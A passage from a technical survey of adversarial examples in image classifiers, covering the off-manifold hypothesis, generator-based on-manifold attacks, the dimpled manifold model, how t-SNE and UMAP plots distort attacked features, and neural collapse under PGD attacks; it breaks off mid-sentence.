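Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many dimensions the data seem to have around one point. On a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours; on a plane it quadruples the number. In many dimensions, nearly all the neighbours are at about the same distance. If *r*₁ to *rₖ* are the distances to the *k* nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate is

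LID = −1 / (average of ln(*rᵢ*/*rₖ*))

Distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a LID of 1.7, whereas 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4 give 8.5.

Xingjun Ma and colleagues (2018) computed local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) from the activations in each layer of a network and found higher values for adversarial examples than for clean ones. They concluded that the adversarial examples lay just off the data manifold, where points can vary in more directions. A detector based on these values performed well at detecting examples from several attacks, including FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

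Pei-Hsuan Lu, Pin-Yu Chen and Chia-Mu Yu reported that detection based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) depended heavily on the confidence setting κ of the Carlini-Wagner attack, and that training the detector on a mixture of settings gave poor results. The detector also failed on examples made against a different network. If high LID were a sign that an example lies off the manifold of natural images, it should not depend so much on which network the attacker used. LID computed from activations may instead reflect how a particular network responds to a particular attack.

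### Errors on the manifold

If the off-manifold hypothesis fully explained adversarial examples, a classifier that was almost perfect on the manifold should have none there. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz et al., 2018), later retitled *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this prediction on data whose manifold is known exactly.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network to tell which of two concentric spheres a point is on. The spheres are in 500 dimensions and have radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then changed the projection in PGD to return the point to its own sphere after every step, and this attack found errors on the spheres themselves. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average only 0.18 away, while the closest two of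 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

Errors can be extremely rare and still lie close to almost every point of a high-dimensional sphere, because most of the sphere's surface lies near its equator, wherever the equator is drawn. Even if all the errors sit in a cap around one pole, a cap that covers a small share of the surface reaches almost to the equator, where most points are. Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman proved in 1977 that no other arrangement keeps errors further away on average, and Gilmer and colleagues use their result to derive an upper limit on the average distance to an error. If a classifier errs on 1% of the inner sphere in 500 dimensions, the limit is about 0.10. Three network architectures came close to this limit.

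Each sphere has 499 dimensions and a codimension of only 1, so nearly every direction runs along the manifold. This makes the spheres an unusual test of the hypothesis, because nearly every direction from a natural picture leads away from the manifold of such pictures. The attack found no errors when the space had fewer than 100 dimensions, and estimates of the dimension of the natural-picture manifold are well below that. Gilmer and colleagues' result therefore shows that errors can occur on a manifold, but not that they are common on the manifold of natural pictures.

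Their own MNIST calculation is further evidence that the geometry of the data does not by itself force errors to be as close to the digits as they are. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data and was on average 6.59 away from a digit. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3.

#### On-manifold attacks on pictures

Stutz and colleagues looked for errors on the manifold of pictures by attacking the input of a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a picture. Changing those numbers slightly gives another picture that the generator can produce, such as an 8 with a shorter tail. They used a separate generator for each class so that the true label would not change.

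On-manifold adversarial examples exist, but they were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. They also became rarer as the classifier saw more training data and its test error fell, while the success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are simply generalisation errors, the mistakes any imperfect classifier makes on new data. Ordinary adversarial examples would then be a separate problem, which more clean training data does not solve.

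Xiao and colleagues reach a less reassuring conclusion. They compared ordinary PGD with PGD on a generator's input. The table shows accuracy under each attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Training | Dataset | PGD on pixels | PGD on the generator's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | MNIST | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| Ordinary | CIFAR-10 | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| Ordinary | ImageNet | 0.00% | 0.26% |
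| PGD | MNIST | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| PGD | CIFAR-10 | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| PGD | ImageNet | 38.88% | 7.23% |

Xiao and colleagues write that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than pixel attacks against both ordinarily trained and PGD-trained networks. For ordinarily trained networks, the comparison supports this only on CIFAR-10. For PGD-trained networks the difference is large, but those networks had been trained against the pixel attack. The attacks' budgets also aren't comparable. The pixel attack's budget limits the change to each pixel, while the on-manifold attack's budget limits the change to the generator's input. As Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, a change within that second limit can alter the picture a great deal.

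A fairer comparison gives both attacks the same L2 budget and number of directions. Xiao and colleagues ranked directions in pixel space by how much the images in a class vary along them. Attacks restricted to the top 500 directions reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 12%, attacks restricted to the bottom 500 reduced it to 22%, and unrestricted PGD reduced it to 5.27%. High-variance directions were therefore somewhat more useful to the attacker, although attacks along either set greatly reduced accuracy.

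The experiment is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples need directions in which clean data hardly vary, but it doesn't show that the attacked pictures stay on the manifold. The top 500 directions only roughly approximate a manifold that may have 20 dimensions, so most of them probably lead off it.

### Why a generator is an uncertain stand-in

Nobody has a formula for the manifold of photographs, so most of these experiments use the output of a trained generator instead. The generator may be unable to produce some natural pictures, which makes those pictures appear to lie off the manifold even when they are clean. It may also produce unnatural pictures, and an "on-manifold" attack can exploit these errors.

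Stutz and colleagues found that some of their letters were misshapen and that most of their on-manifold examples on CelebA, a dataset of faces, were not very realistic. They also found a weaker link between on-manifold errors and test error on Fashion-MNIST, which they attribute to the generator.

A generator's error in reproducing clean images can hide the effect of a small perturbation almost completely, which makes the perturbation hard to measure. Suppose the nearest image a generator can produce is an L2 distance of 3 from a clean photograph. Adding a Carlini-Wagner perturbation of length 0.17, at a right angle to the difference between the two images, raises the distance only to √(9 + 0.029), or about 3.005.

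Another difficulty is that a large step along the manifold can change the true label, for example by turning a 5 into a real 6. Training the generator on only one class makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

### The dimpled manifold model

The off-manifold hypothesis does not explain why the class boundary is so close to the manifold. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose an explanation in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*.

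Natural images of cats and dogs can be pictured as points scattered across a horizontal sheet halfway up a room. Shamir and colleagues argue that training produces a decision boundary that is a second sheet, lying almost flat against the first, rather than the vertical walls one might expect between the cats and the dogs. The boundary passes just below the cats and just above the dogs, so that everything above it is classified as a cat. The dimples are the shallow bulges that put the boundary on the correct side of each group.

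"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" describes training as two phases. In the clinging phase, which takes the first few passes through the data, the decision boundary moves close to the image manifold. In the slower dimpling phase, the boundary bends around the training images. Gentle bends are enough if the network's confidence changes steeply perpendicular to the manifold, so training favours steep slopes in that direction.

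In this model, an attacker gets a cat image classified as a dog by moving it a short way down through the boundary, even though the nearest real dog image may be far off across the sheet. That would explain why perturbations are small and look like noise rather than like dogs. Adversarial training would mainly make the dimples deeper. The model is an alternative to the view that perturbations consist of predictive but fragile features, although Shamir and colleagues regard the two as complementary.

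#### How well the evidence fits

In two and three dimensions, Shamir and colleagues plotted the decision boundary during training and saw it cling to the data manifold and then form dimples, as predicted. For CIFAR-10, they measured the average distance from test images to the boundary, which fell during the first few epochs and then fluctuated. They note that this distance was already small at the start, so the clinging phase is less distinct than in the toy examples.

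They also approximated the manifold of real pictures with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. They split PGD perturbations into a part along this manifold and a part perpendicular to it. In the examples they show, the perpendicular part was almost enough to change the label by itself. The part along the manifold was small and barely affected the logits, but it looked meaningful. On an 8 that the attack had turned into a 2, for example, it darkened the strokes that close the two loops. PGD needed much larger perturbations when they restricted it to the manifold from the start, while restricting it to the perpendicular directions made little difference.

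One objection is that restricting an attack to almost any small set of directions would give similar distances. If the manifold has a hundredth as many dimensions as pixel space, a random gradient has about a tenth of its length along the manifold. For a roughly linear loss, an attack restricted to the manifold then needs a perturbation about ten times as long, whether or not the boundary has dimples. A fair test would compare the manifold with other sets of the same number of directions. Xiao and colleagues' experiment with the top and bottom 500 directions comes close to this test. The attack did better in the directions where the data vary most, while the dimpled manifold model seems to predict the reverse.

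It is harder to dismiss the fact that the on-manifold part looks meaningful, but an autoencoder trained on pictures tends to produce picture-like changes. Shamir and colleagues say that the main thing their model doesn't explain is transfer between different networks. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) lists the model among several competing accounts and calls the existence of adversarial examples an open problem.

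### Defense-GAN as an experiment

If adversarial perturbations lead off the manifold, moving a picture back to the nearest point on the manifold should remove them. Defense-GAN, which Pouya Samangouei, Maya Kabkab and Rama Chellappa introduced in 2018, is a defence built on this idea, and it can also serve as a test of it. It uses the generator *G* of a generative adversarial network (GAN), trained on clean pictures only:

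1. Start from a random input *z* to the generator.
2. Change *z* by gradient descent to reduce ‖*G*(*z*) − *x*‖₂², the squared distance between the generated picture and the picture *x* to be classified.
3. Repeat from several random starts and keep the closest result.
4. Classify *G*(*z*) instead of *x*.

On one of the MNIST networks in the original experiments, accuracy without the defence was about 22% under FGSM with ε = 0.3, 18% under RAND+FGSM with the same budget, and 14% under the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack. With the defence, it was about 99% under all three attacks. Accuracy was lower on Fashion-MNIST.

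The three results support the hypothesis to different degrees. FGSM turns black background pixels grey, and a generator trained only on digits with black backgrounds cannot reproduce the grey, so the projection removes a change that did move the image off the manifold. RAND+FGSM does much the same. The Carlini-Wagner result is weaker evidence, because its examples lie so close to the class boundary that replacing one with an approximate copy might restore the correct label even if the example were on the manifold.

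These attacks also computed their gradients from the classifier alone, ignoring the projection. Later in 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked the classifier and projection together and reduced accuracy on MNIST to roughly half. They also searched the generator's outputs and found images close to clean digits that the classifier mislabelled. A perfect projection would leave these images unchanged, but the actual projection often alters them, which probably explains some of the remaining robustness. Defense-GAN therefore removed perturbations that pointed off the generator's manifold, but an attacker who knew about the defense could find errors on that manifold.

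### Work from 2025 and 2026

Salvatore and colleagues examine the region that a network assigns to each class. For example, they define the network's perceptual manifold for cats as the set of all inputs that it labels "cat" with over 90% confidence. They sample this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the confidence passes 90%.

The participation ratio measures the dimension of the samples. It is the square of the sum of the variances along all the principal directions, divided by the sum of the squared variances. Variances of 1, 1 and 0, for example, give 2²/2 = 2 dimensions. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the samples had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural pictures of a class. A class region that extends along nearly every dimension of pixel space is likely to pass close to any given picture. Across 18 networks,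 those with lower-dimensional class regions were more robust.

The high dimension is consistent with adversarial examples lying off the natural manifold, but the measurement partly depends on how vulnerable the network is. If a small change is enough to make the network classify random noise as a cat, the samples remain almost entirely noise. Because noise varies in every direction, the participation ratio is then close to its maximum whatever the class. Similarly, with the image-and-text model CLIP, a meaningless string of letters produced about as many dimensions as "a photo of a bedroom". A high dimension may therefore largely reflect the fact that small changes can move almost any input into almost any class.

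Their mathematical argument also explains only part of the effect. It models a class region as an ellipsoid and shows that the expected squared distance to it from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid gains dimensions. A squared distance of 50 is still an L2 distance of about 7, four times the largest perturbation that a budget of 8/255 allows on CIFAR-10.

Recent attacks use generative models to look for errors closer to natural images. *NatADiff* (2025) steers a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, towards the border between two classes. For 12 pairs of classes, its adversarial images formed clusters between the true class and the target class in two-dimensional plots of a network's features. These plots distort distances, so they cannot show how far the images are from either class, and an image's position in feature space does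 not show where it lies relative to the image manifold.

*Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) applies the off-manifold hypothesis to transfer, the problem that Shamir and colleagues left open. It argues that an attack computed on one network drifts off the manifold into regions where it exploits peculiarities that other networks do not share. The proposed remedy is to pull the picture back towards the manifold during the attack, often by resizing it or reducing its colour depth. These operations remove fine detail from any picture, so better transfer would not by itself show that the pictures had moved closer to the manifold.

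## How class clusters change in the network's features

The data manifold is defined in pixel space, but the network computes a picture's label from its last-layer features. An attack therefore succeeds only if it moves those features across a class boundary. It is harder to find out how far past the boundary they move and whether the attacked pictures still form groups there. A CIFAR-10 network may have 512 features, so most researchers reduce them to a two-dimensional scatter plot, usually with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) or UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection).

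### From 512 numbers to two

Both methods try to keep neighbours together. t-SNE works as follows:

1. For each point, convert the distances to all other points into shares that add up to 1. A point at distance *d* gets a share proportional to exp(−*d*²/2σ²). If σ = 1 and there are only three other points, at distances 1, 2 and 3, their shares are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01.
2. Set σ separately for each point, so that the shares always spread over roughly the same number of neighbours. The user chooses this number, called the perplexity.
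3. Lay the points out on a page and give each pair a similarity proportional to 1/(1 + *d*²), where *d* is now the distance on the page.
4. Move the points by gradient descent until the similarities on the page match the original shares as closely as possible.

The formula in step 3 falls more slowly with distance than the one in step 1, giving 0.1 instead of 0.011 at a distance of 3. Two points with a very small share therefore have to be far apart on the page, which opens wide gaps between clusters.

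UMAP also measures distances relative to each point's own neighbourhood and then adjusts a layout by gradient descent. It can work on a few pairs at a time, pulling neighbours together and pushing randomly chosen pairs apart, because it does not scale the similarities in the layout to a fixed total. Principal component analysis (PCA) is much simpler, since it keeps only the two directions along which the features vary most.

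### What such a picture cannot show

If the features form round, well-separated clusters, t-SNE draws separate clusters. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that it can also draw separate clusters when the features do not form such clusters. They measure separation with the silhouette score, which takes a point's average distance to the nearest other cluster, subtracts its average distance to its own cluster, and divides by the larger of the two.

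Suppose any two points of the same class are 1 apart and any two points of different classes are 10 apart. The silhouette score is (10 − 1)/10 = 0.9. Adding 9,900 to every squared distance changes the distances to 99.5 and 100, and the score falls to 0.005, so the clusters have practically disappeared. t-SNE still draws exactly the same picture, because the addition multiplies every exponential in step 1 by the same factor, which cancels when the shares are scaled to add up to 1.

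A t-SNE plot could therefore hide an attack's effect, even if the attack wasn't designed to do this. If the attack moved each picture's features the same distance in an unrelated direction, it would add nearly the same amount to every squared distance between attacked pictures. The classes would become much looser, but a t-SNE plot of the attacked pictures alone would hardly change.

A tight class and a loose one can also appear the same size in the plot, because the separate σ for each point removes differences in density, as *InfoClus* (2025) notes. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) warns that t-SNE and UMAP may not preserve the relative positions of clusters in the original space. In tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, *EmbedOR* (2025) found that both methods also stretched some short distances, which can separate true neighbours.

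t-SNE plots can hide outliers, which is a particular problem for research on attacks. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE cannot draw one point far away from all the others, and in their experiments it often placed distant outliers inside a cluster. An attacked picture whose features resemble those of no clean picture may therefore appear in the middle of the ship cluster.

The layout of a plot also depends on which points it includes. When Bergam and colleagues added one point at the centre of two high-dimensional clusters, the clusters merged into a single blob in the plot. In many dimensions, the centre is closer to every point than the points are to one another, so it becomes a near neighbour of them all. Adding attacked images to a plot can therefore move the clean ones.

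### Three attacks on the same 9,276 pictures

The most direct comparison of attacks comes from Steinberg and Munro (2021), in *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs*. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, which labelled 9,276 of the 10,000 test pictures correctly, and ran three untargeted attacks on those 9,276:

- FGSM with ε = 3/255 left an accuracy of 17.2%.
- BIM, with ten steps of 1/255 and the same ε, left 0.5%.
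- The L2 Carlini-Wagner attack, with five values of *c* and up to 1,000 steps for each, left 0.0%.

They rounded the FGSM and BIM pictures to 8-bit values but not the Carlini-Wagner ones, because rounding essentially undid that attack.

To grade the projection, they introduced a score called POP-2, for "preserving output predictions" in two dimensions. It is the share of attacked pictures whose nearest clean picture in the plot belongs to the class the network assigns to the attacked one. The score assumes that a faithful plot puts a picture the network labels a ship near the clean ships.

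The table gives averages over 100 random seeds. For the "joint" rows, Steinberg and Munro fitted the projection to clean and attacked images together. For the "clean only" rows, they fitted it to clean images and then used it to place the attacked ones. Parametric UMAP trains a small network to compute the projection.

| Projection | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP, joint | 0.862 | 0.995 | 0.347 |
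| Parametric UMAP, joint | 0.859 | 0.990 | 0.337 |
| t-SNE, joint | 0.855 | 0.995 | 0.214 |
| Parametric UMAP, clean only | 0.819 | 0.977 | 0.263 |
| PCA, joint | 0.290 | 0.406 | 0.197 |
| PCA, clean only | 0.289 | 0.377 | 0.206 |
| UMAP, clean only | 0.159 | 0.138 | 0.120 |

UMAP has both the highest and the lowest scores. For BIM, the same features of the same pictures score 0.995 when UMAP places all the pictures at once, but 0.138 when it adds the attacked pictures afterwards, which is not much better than guessing among ten classes. A reader who saw only the second plot might conclude that BIM had scattered the classes.

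The 0.995 agreement is good evidence that BIM leaves the grouping by predicted label intact, because a projection is unlikely to produce a match that close by chance. Agreement by true label would be very low, because BIM changed the predicted label of 99.5% of the pictures and nearly all of those have a clean picture of the new class as their nearest neighbour. At most about 1% of the pictures can have a nearest neighbour of their true class.

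#### Where airplanes, automobiles and birds land

In the joint UMAP plot, the clean pictures form one cluster per class, with the vehicles on one side and the animals on the other. The airplane and bird clusters connect the two sides. FGSM sends each class somewhere different:

- Many attacked airplanes gather in the region between the airplanes and the birds.
- A large share of the attacked automobiles fill the truck cluster fairly evenly.
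- The attacked birds spread more widely than either.

Steinberg and Munro also compared where the three attacks moved airplanes in a parametric UMAP layout fitted only to clean pictures. FGSM and BIM both turned some airplanes into ships, but the FGSM ones lay at the left end of the ship cluster and the BIM ones at the right end. The Carlini-Wagner airplanes were concentrated just outside the airplane cluster, and a noticeable number lay above it, in an area with few clean pictures of any class and almost no FGSM or BIM airplanes.

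### How far past the boundary?

A simple model accounts for much of this, although it is an interpretation that the experiment did not test. In this model, the airplanes are centred at −1 on a line, the ships at +1, and the class boundary is at 0. A minimum-distance attack on an airplane stops just past 0, perhaps at 0.02, while BIM can move it to +1 or beyond. FGSM's single step may end at 0.4, or still below 0, as for the 17.2% that kept their label.

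At +1, the nearest clean picture is almost certainly a ship. At 0.02, it could be from either class, so the Carlini-Wagner attack should have the lowest score, as it does. A higher κ would move the attack's examples towards +1 and should raise the score.

The model doesn't explain why the Carlini-Wagner score is below one half, roughly the score expected from choosing between two classes at random. Part of the reason may be that each attacked picture's clean original is in the same projection. If the attack hardly moves the features, the nearest clean picture may be the original, which counts as a failure. Pictures of a third class can also be nearby. The projection also has few neighbors to guide where it places points from a thinly populated border, which may be why t-SNE and UMAP agree closely on FGSM and BIM but differ by 0.13 on Carlini-Wagner.

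Steinberg and Munro write that the low scores may mean POP-2 does not suit this attack, and they leave open whether a different score or projection would fix the problem. They suggest that the position just outside the airplane cluster may reflect how small the perturbations are. Computing the same score on the original 512 features would show how much of the problem comes from the projection, but they report it only for two dimensions.

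POP-2 also cannot detect overshoot. An attacked airplane at +3 is well outside the ship cluster, but its nearest clean neighbour is still a ship. A score near 1 therefore shows that the attacked pictures are on their new label's side of the boundary, but not that they lie among the clean pictures there.

### Attempts to restore the clusters

If attacks move pictures into the wrong cluster, a defence could train the network to keep them in the right one. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2020) try this in *Class-Aware Domain Adaptation for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. Their method, CADA, adds a second, smaller network that learns to tell clean pictures from attacked ones by their features, while the main network learns to make their features indistinguishable. This alone could mix up the classes, so the second network also learns to identify the true class of each attacked picture, which rewards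 the main network for keeping the classes apart.

Hou and colleagues drew t-SNE plots of CIFAR-10 test pictures, coloured by true class, for an undefended network and several defended ones. In the undefended network, the clean pictures formed separate clusters and the attacked ones clustered with the wrong classes. In networks with adversarial training, clean pictures still grouped fairly well, but the classes of attacked pictures overlapped heavily. These networks' greater robustness can produce this overlap, because when about half of the attacks fail, each true class is split between its own cluster and others, as in the first section's example of cats and dogs.

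The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that rewards similar outputs for a clean picture and its attacked version.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.66% | 25.65% | 9.26% | 7.31% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 86.28% | 63.05% | 33.18% | 48.96% |
| TRADES | 84.22% | 69.54% | 40.50% | 54.85% |
| CADA | 86.55% | 73.93% | 71.31% | 71.59% |

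Hou and colleagues describe CADA's classes as almost perfectly separated in the t-SNE plots, for both clean and attacked pictures. That is hard to reconcile with the table, in which CADA mislabels 28% of the PGD examples. Those pictures should appear in the wrong clusters, unless the plot makes the features look better separated than they are.

The accuracies may also be unreliable. BIM and PGD differ mainly in PGD's random start, yet BIM lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy far more, which suggests that the two attacks were not set up comparably. CADA's 71% is also far above the 50.49% that the best PGD-trained network in Pan and Yao's benchmark kept under AutoAttack at almost the same perturbation budget. Because CADA was not tested against an attack that strong, gradient masking could explain its higher accuracy.

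*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Local and Global Compactness* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2020) adds two penalties to adversarial training. The first pulls the features of a clean picture and its attacked version together. The second pulls the features of pictures in the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart, with the push weighted 100 times less than the pull. On MNIST, under PGD with ε = 0.325, the first penalty raised accuracy from 88.1% to 91.43%, and both together raised it to 94.52%. The gain was much smaller on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, where the full method, which has further terms, reached 44.72%, compared with 44.08% for ordinary adversarial training.

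The t-SNE plots from Bui and colleagues mark only the attacked pictures that fooled the network. These were scattered widely among the clean pictures without the penalties, but gathered in a sparse region away from the dense clusters when the penalties were added. Density in a t-SNE plot means little by itself, but Bui and colleagues also found that the network spread its probability over several classes for these pictures. This uncertainty doesn't depend on the projection, and it suggests that the pictures lay near class boundaries.

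This would mean that a fixed-budget attack can also end just past 0 on the line from −1 to +1. It moves deep into the wrong class only if it has budget left after crossing the boundary, and against a robust network it may use most of its budget just to get there.

### Layer by layer

An attacked picture starts out almost identical to its original. In *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE*, Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2024) looked for where in the network's layers the two diverge. They studied two undefended CIFAR-10 networks. WRN-28-10 is a standard design with 28 convolutional layers, while DENSER has 10 and was designed by an evolutionary search. They attacked both with 100 steps of APGD, using an L-infinity budget of 8/255 or an L2 budget of 0.5. The attacks reduced accuracy almost to zero.

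For each layer they made a joint t-SNE plot and measured, for every clean picture, the distance on the page to its attacked version and to the nearest clean picture of another class. If the attacked version was closer, the pair counted as overlapping. The share of overlapping pairs stayed close to 1 in the early layers and fell to almost zero by the end:

- In WRN-28-10, the steepest fall came in the last of three groups of blocks. The share was near zero after the first block of that group for the L-infinity attack and after the second for the L2 attack.
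- In DENSER, under the L2 attack, the pairs mostly stayed together until the last convolution.
- In DENSER, under the L-infinity attack, the share dropped sharply at the fourth convolution, returned almost to 1 a few layers later, and reached zero at the last convolution.

The temporary drop in DENSER could be real, because a layer can discard a difference that an earlier one amplified. But t-SNE computes a new layout for each layer, so one unlucky layout could also produce the drop. The low values at the end are more convincing, because almost every pair fails the test for overlap even though the wide spacing between clean classes there makes the test lenient.

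In the plots of DENSER's final layer, which show its logits, clean pictures cluster by true label. The attacked pictures also form clusters, but each contains pictures with several true labels. This is consistent with the attacked pictures grouping by predicted label, although Valentim and colleagues coloured the points only by true label. In WRN-28-10, the attacked pictures are more scattered but still form mixed clusters.

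At DENSER's last convolutional layer, the points for attacked pictures seem to surround those for clean ones. *CLIPure* (2025) also reports that clean and attacked pictures are in separate regions of a t-SNE plot of CLIP's features. That plot used only 30 CIFAR-10 pictures, which is very few for t-SNE because one extra point can disrupt the layout.

Valentim and colleagues tested one trained copy of each network and could not reproduce their WRN-28-10 results after retraining that network. The layer at which clean and attacked images separate may therefore depend as much on the training as on the architecture.

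### Measurements without a flat picture

Distances measured in the full feature space avoid the distortions of a plot. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Salient Feature Extractor for Adversarial Defense on Deep Neural Networks*, compared clean and attacked pictures on four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, measuring how far pictures lie from the centre of their class and how far apart the class centres lie. They report that in every case the attack spread out each class and brought the centres closer together.

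One of the attacks was DeepFool, which looks for a small perturbation. The other simply lowered the picture's contrast until the label changed, without using any gradients, and it had the same effect. Looser classes with closer centres are therefore not a mark of gradient-based attacks. They are also what grouping by true label would produce whenever pictures of one class receive several different wrong labels. (The printed formula for the spread subtracts the average distance from 1, so it would fall as a class spread out. The reported rise only makes sense if the plotted values omit that subtraction.)

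Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) made more detailed measurements in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained 48 small networks on 1,000 MNIST digits, some normally and some on single-step attacks, and compared the features of 1,000 test digits before and after an attack. They measured how far the features move on average, relative to the typical distance between two clean digits. They also measured recovery, the share of attacked digits whose clean original is among their ten nearest clean neighbours.

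The attacks were FGSM, an L2 step along the gradient, and a step that divides the gradient by its largest entry. The third attack has the same L-infinity limit as FGSM, but only the pixel with the largest gradient changes by the full ε. The table shows how many percentage points each attack lowered accuracy at ε = 16/255 (ε = 1.0 for the L2 attack).

| Training | FGSM | L2 step | Scaled L-infinity step |
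|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.7 | 46.4 | 12.7 |
| On FGSM | 18.6 | 23.9 | 4.1 |
| On the L2 step | 23.1 | 22.0 | 5.0 |
| On the scaled L-infinity step | 37.8 | 32.0 | 8.9 |
| Average L2 length of the perturbation | 1.33 | 0.76 | 0.32 |

Ismalej and colleagues conclude that accuracy and geometry can rank defences in opposite ways. When each of their three defended networks faces the attack it trained on, one loses only 8.9 points of accuracy and looks the most robust, although its features move the most. But the attack it trained on is by far the weakest. When all three networks face the same attack, that network does worst in every comparison, which agrees with the geometry. The rankings therefore disagree because the networks were tested against attacks of unequal strength, as Ismalej and colleagues themselves explain.

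The main measurements come from a three-dimensional embedding, which seems to lose many neighbours. At this budget, recovery in the embedding averaged 55% over the three attacks for the network trained on the scaled step. Recovery in the original 64 features was about 87% for an ordinary network under FGSM, the most damaging of the three attacks, even though the ordinary network's features moved at least as far in every comparison.

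FGSM reduced that network's accuracy from 89.3% to 29.6%. Together with the 87%, this means that more than half of all the attacked digits crossed a class boundary but still had their own original among their ten nearest clean neighbours. The perturbations had an average L2 length of 1.33, about the same as the 1.36 that Carlini and Wagner reported for the easiest targets on another MNIST network. With perturbations this small, a single-step attack can leave digits near the boundary, much as a minimum-distance attack would. The ten steps of BIM on CIFAR-10, by contrast, moved nearly every picture into the neighbourhood of its new class.

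## Measuring class geometry under attack

The nearest neighbours of an attacked image show which class it has joined, but not whether the classes as a whole have kept their arrangement. Networks trained for a long time arrange the classes so regularly that researchers can measure quite precisely how an attack disturbs the arrangement.

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied three types of network on seven datasets and kept training after the networks had labelled every training picture correctly. The loss can still fall at that stage because the probability of the true class can always get closer to 1. During this extra training, the features approached a simple pattern, named neural collapse in the paper, in which all pictures of a class lie at nearly the same point and the points for different classes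 are spread out as evenly as possible.

### The four conditions

The centred class mean is the average feature vector of a class minus the average over all the classes. Neural collapse consists of four conditions, and each measure in the table is zero when the collapse is complete.

| Condition | What happens | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| NC1 | The pictures of each class gather at their class mean | Variance within classes, relative to the variance between class means |
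| NC2 | The class means have equal lengths and equal angles between them | Variation in the lengths, and the average error in the cosines |
| NC3 | The last layer's weights for each class point the same way as its class mean | Distance between the two after scaling |
| NC4 | The network chooses the class whose average is nearest | Share of pictures on which the two choices differ |

The number of classes, *C*, determines the angle θ between any two class means. Suppose every mean has length 1. The means are measured from their centre, so they add up to zero, and the squared length of their sum is also zero. That squared length expands to *C* + *C*(*C* − 1) cos θ, so cos θ = −1/(*C* − 1). The angle is 120° for three classes, about 96.4° for ten and 90.6° for 100. No arrangement can put every pair further apart, because a squared length can't be negative. Mathematicians call this arrangement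 a simplex equiangular tight frame, or simplex for short.

Most of the theory uses the "unconstrained features" model, which treats the features as numbers that training can set freely. *Neural Collapse* (Kothapalli, 2022) reviews this model. Under suitable assumptions, the best choice of features is a simplex. Real networks have to compute their features from pictures, and *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed, 2022) notes that they typically don't reach exact collapse, partly because the deep layers can't rearrange their inputs arbitrarily. Su and colleagues point out a more basic limitation for studying attacks, which is that the simplest model contains no pictures and so can't predict what a change to a picture will do.

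### A triangle under attack

Suppose a network with three classes has collapsed completely. Its class means A, B and C have length 1 and lie 120° apart, so A + B + C = 0, and every picture maps to its class mean.

An untargeted attack sends half of class A to B and half to C. When the pictures are grouped by true label, class A's mean is now (B + C)/2 = −A/2, which points in the opposite direction from its original mean. Every picture in the class is √3/2 (about 0.87) away from this new mean. If the attack splits the other two classes in the same way, the variance within classes is three times the variance between class means in each of the two dimensions, and NC1 rises from 0 to 6. (Kothapalli's version divides by the number of classes, which gives 2.) When the pictures are grouped by predicted label, NC1 is still 0 because every picture sits on one of the three original points.

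The true-label means, −A/2, −B/2 and −C/2, still form a regular triangle, half as large and upside down. This regularity would be hard to detect in practice because, with ten classes, an even split leaves means only a ninth as long, and real attacks don't split classes evenly. With means this short, an attack that turns cats into dogs slightly more often than into other classes could change the angles a great deal.

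Suppose a targeted attack moves all of A to B, all of B to C and all of C to A. The class means still form the same triangle, but with the labels permuted. If we group the pictures by true label, each still lies at its class mean and the means are still 120° apart, so NC1 and NC2 hold. NC3 and NC4 fail, because the pictures of class A now lie in the direction of the network's weights for B. If we group them by target label instead, all four conditions hold.

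### PGD against collapsed networks

Su and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on real networks. They trained a VGG-11 and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs, three times each. They then used PGD, with ten steps of 2/255 and ε = 8/255, to attack the training images, because collapse occurs on those. The attack lowered accuracy from 100% to 0%.

The untargeted attack destroyed the class structure when examples were grouped by true label, but barely changed the directions of the class averages when they were grouped by predicted label. Smaller budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 did less damage. Su and colleagues describe the changes in direction as generally small and give 0.2 radians (11.4°) as a yardstick, compared with the 96.4° between two clean classes. They call the effect "cluster leaping" and also found it on CIFAR-100.

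As they point out, an untargeted attack did not have to produce this result, because it only pushes a picture away from its true label. The form of the gradient offers a likely explanation. For a picture of class *y*, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the features is

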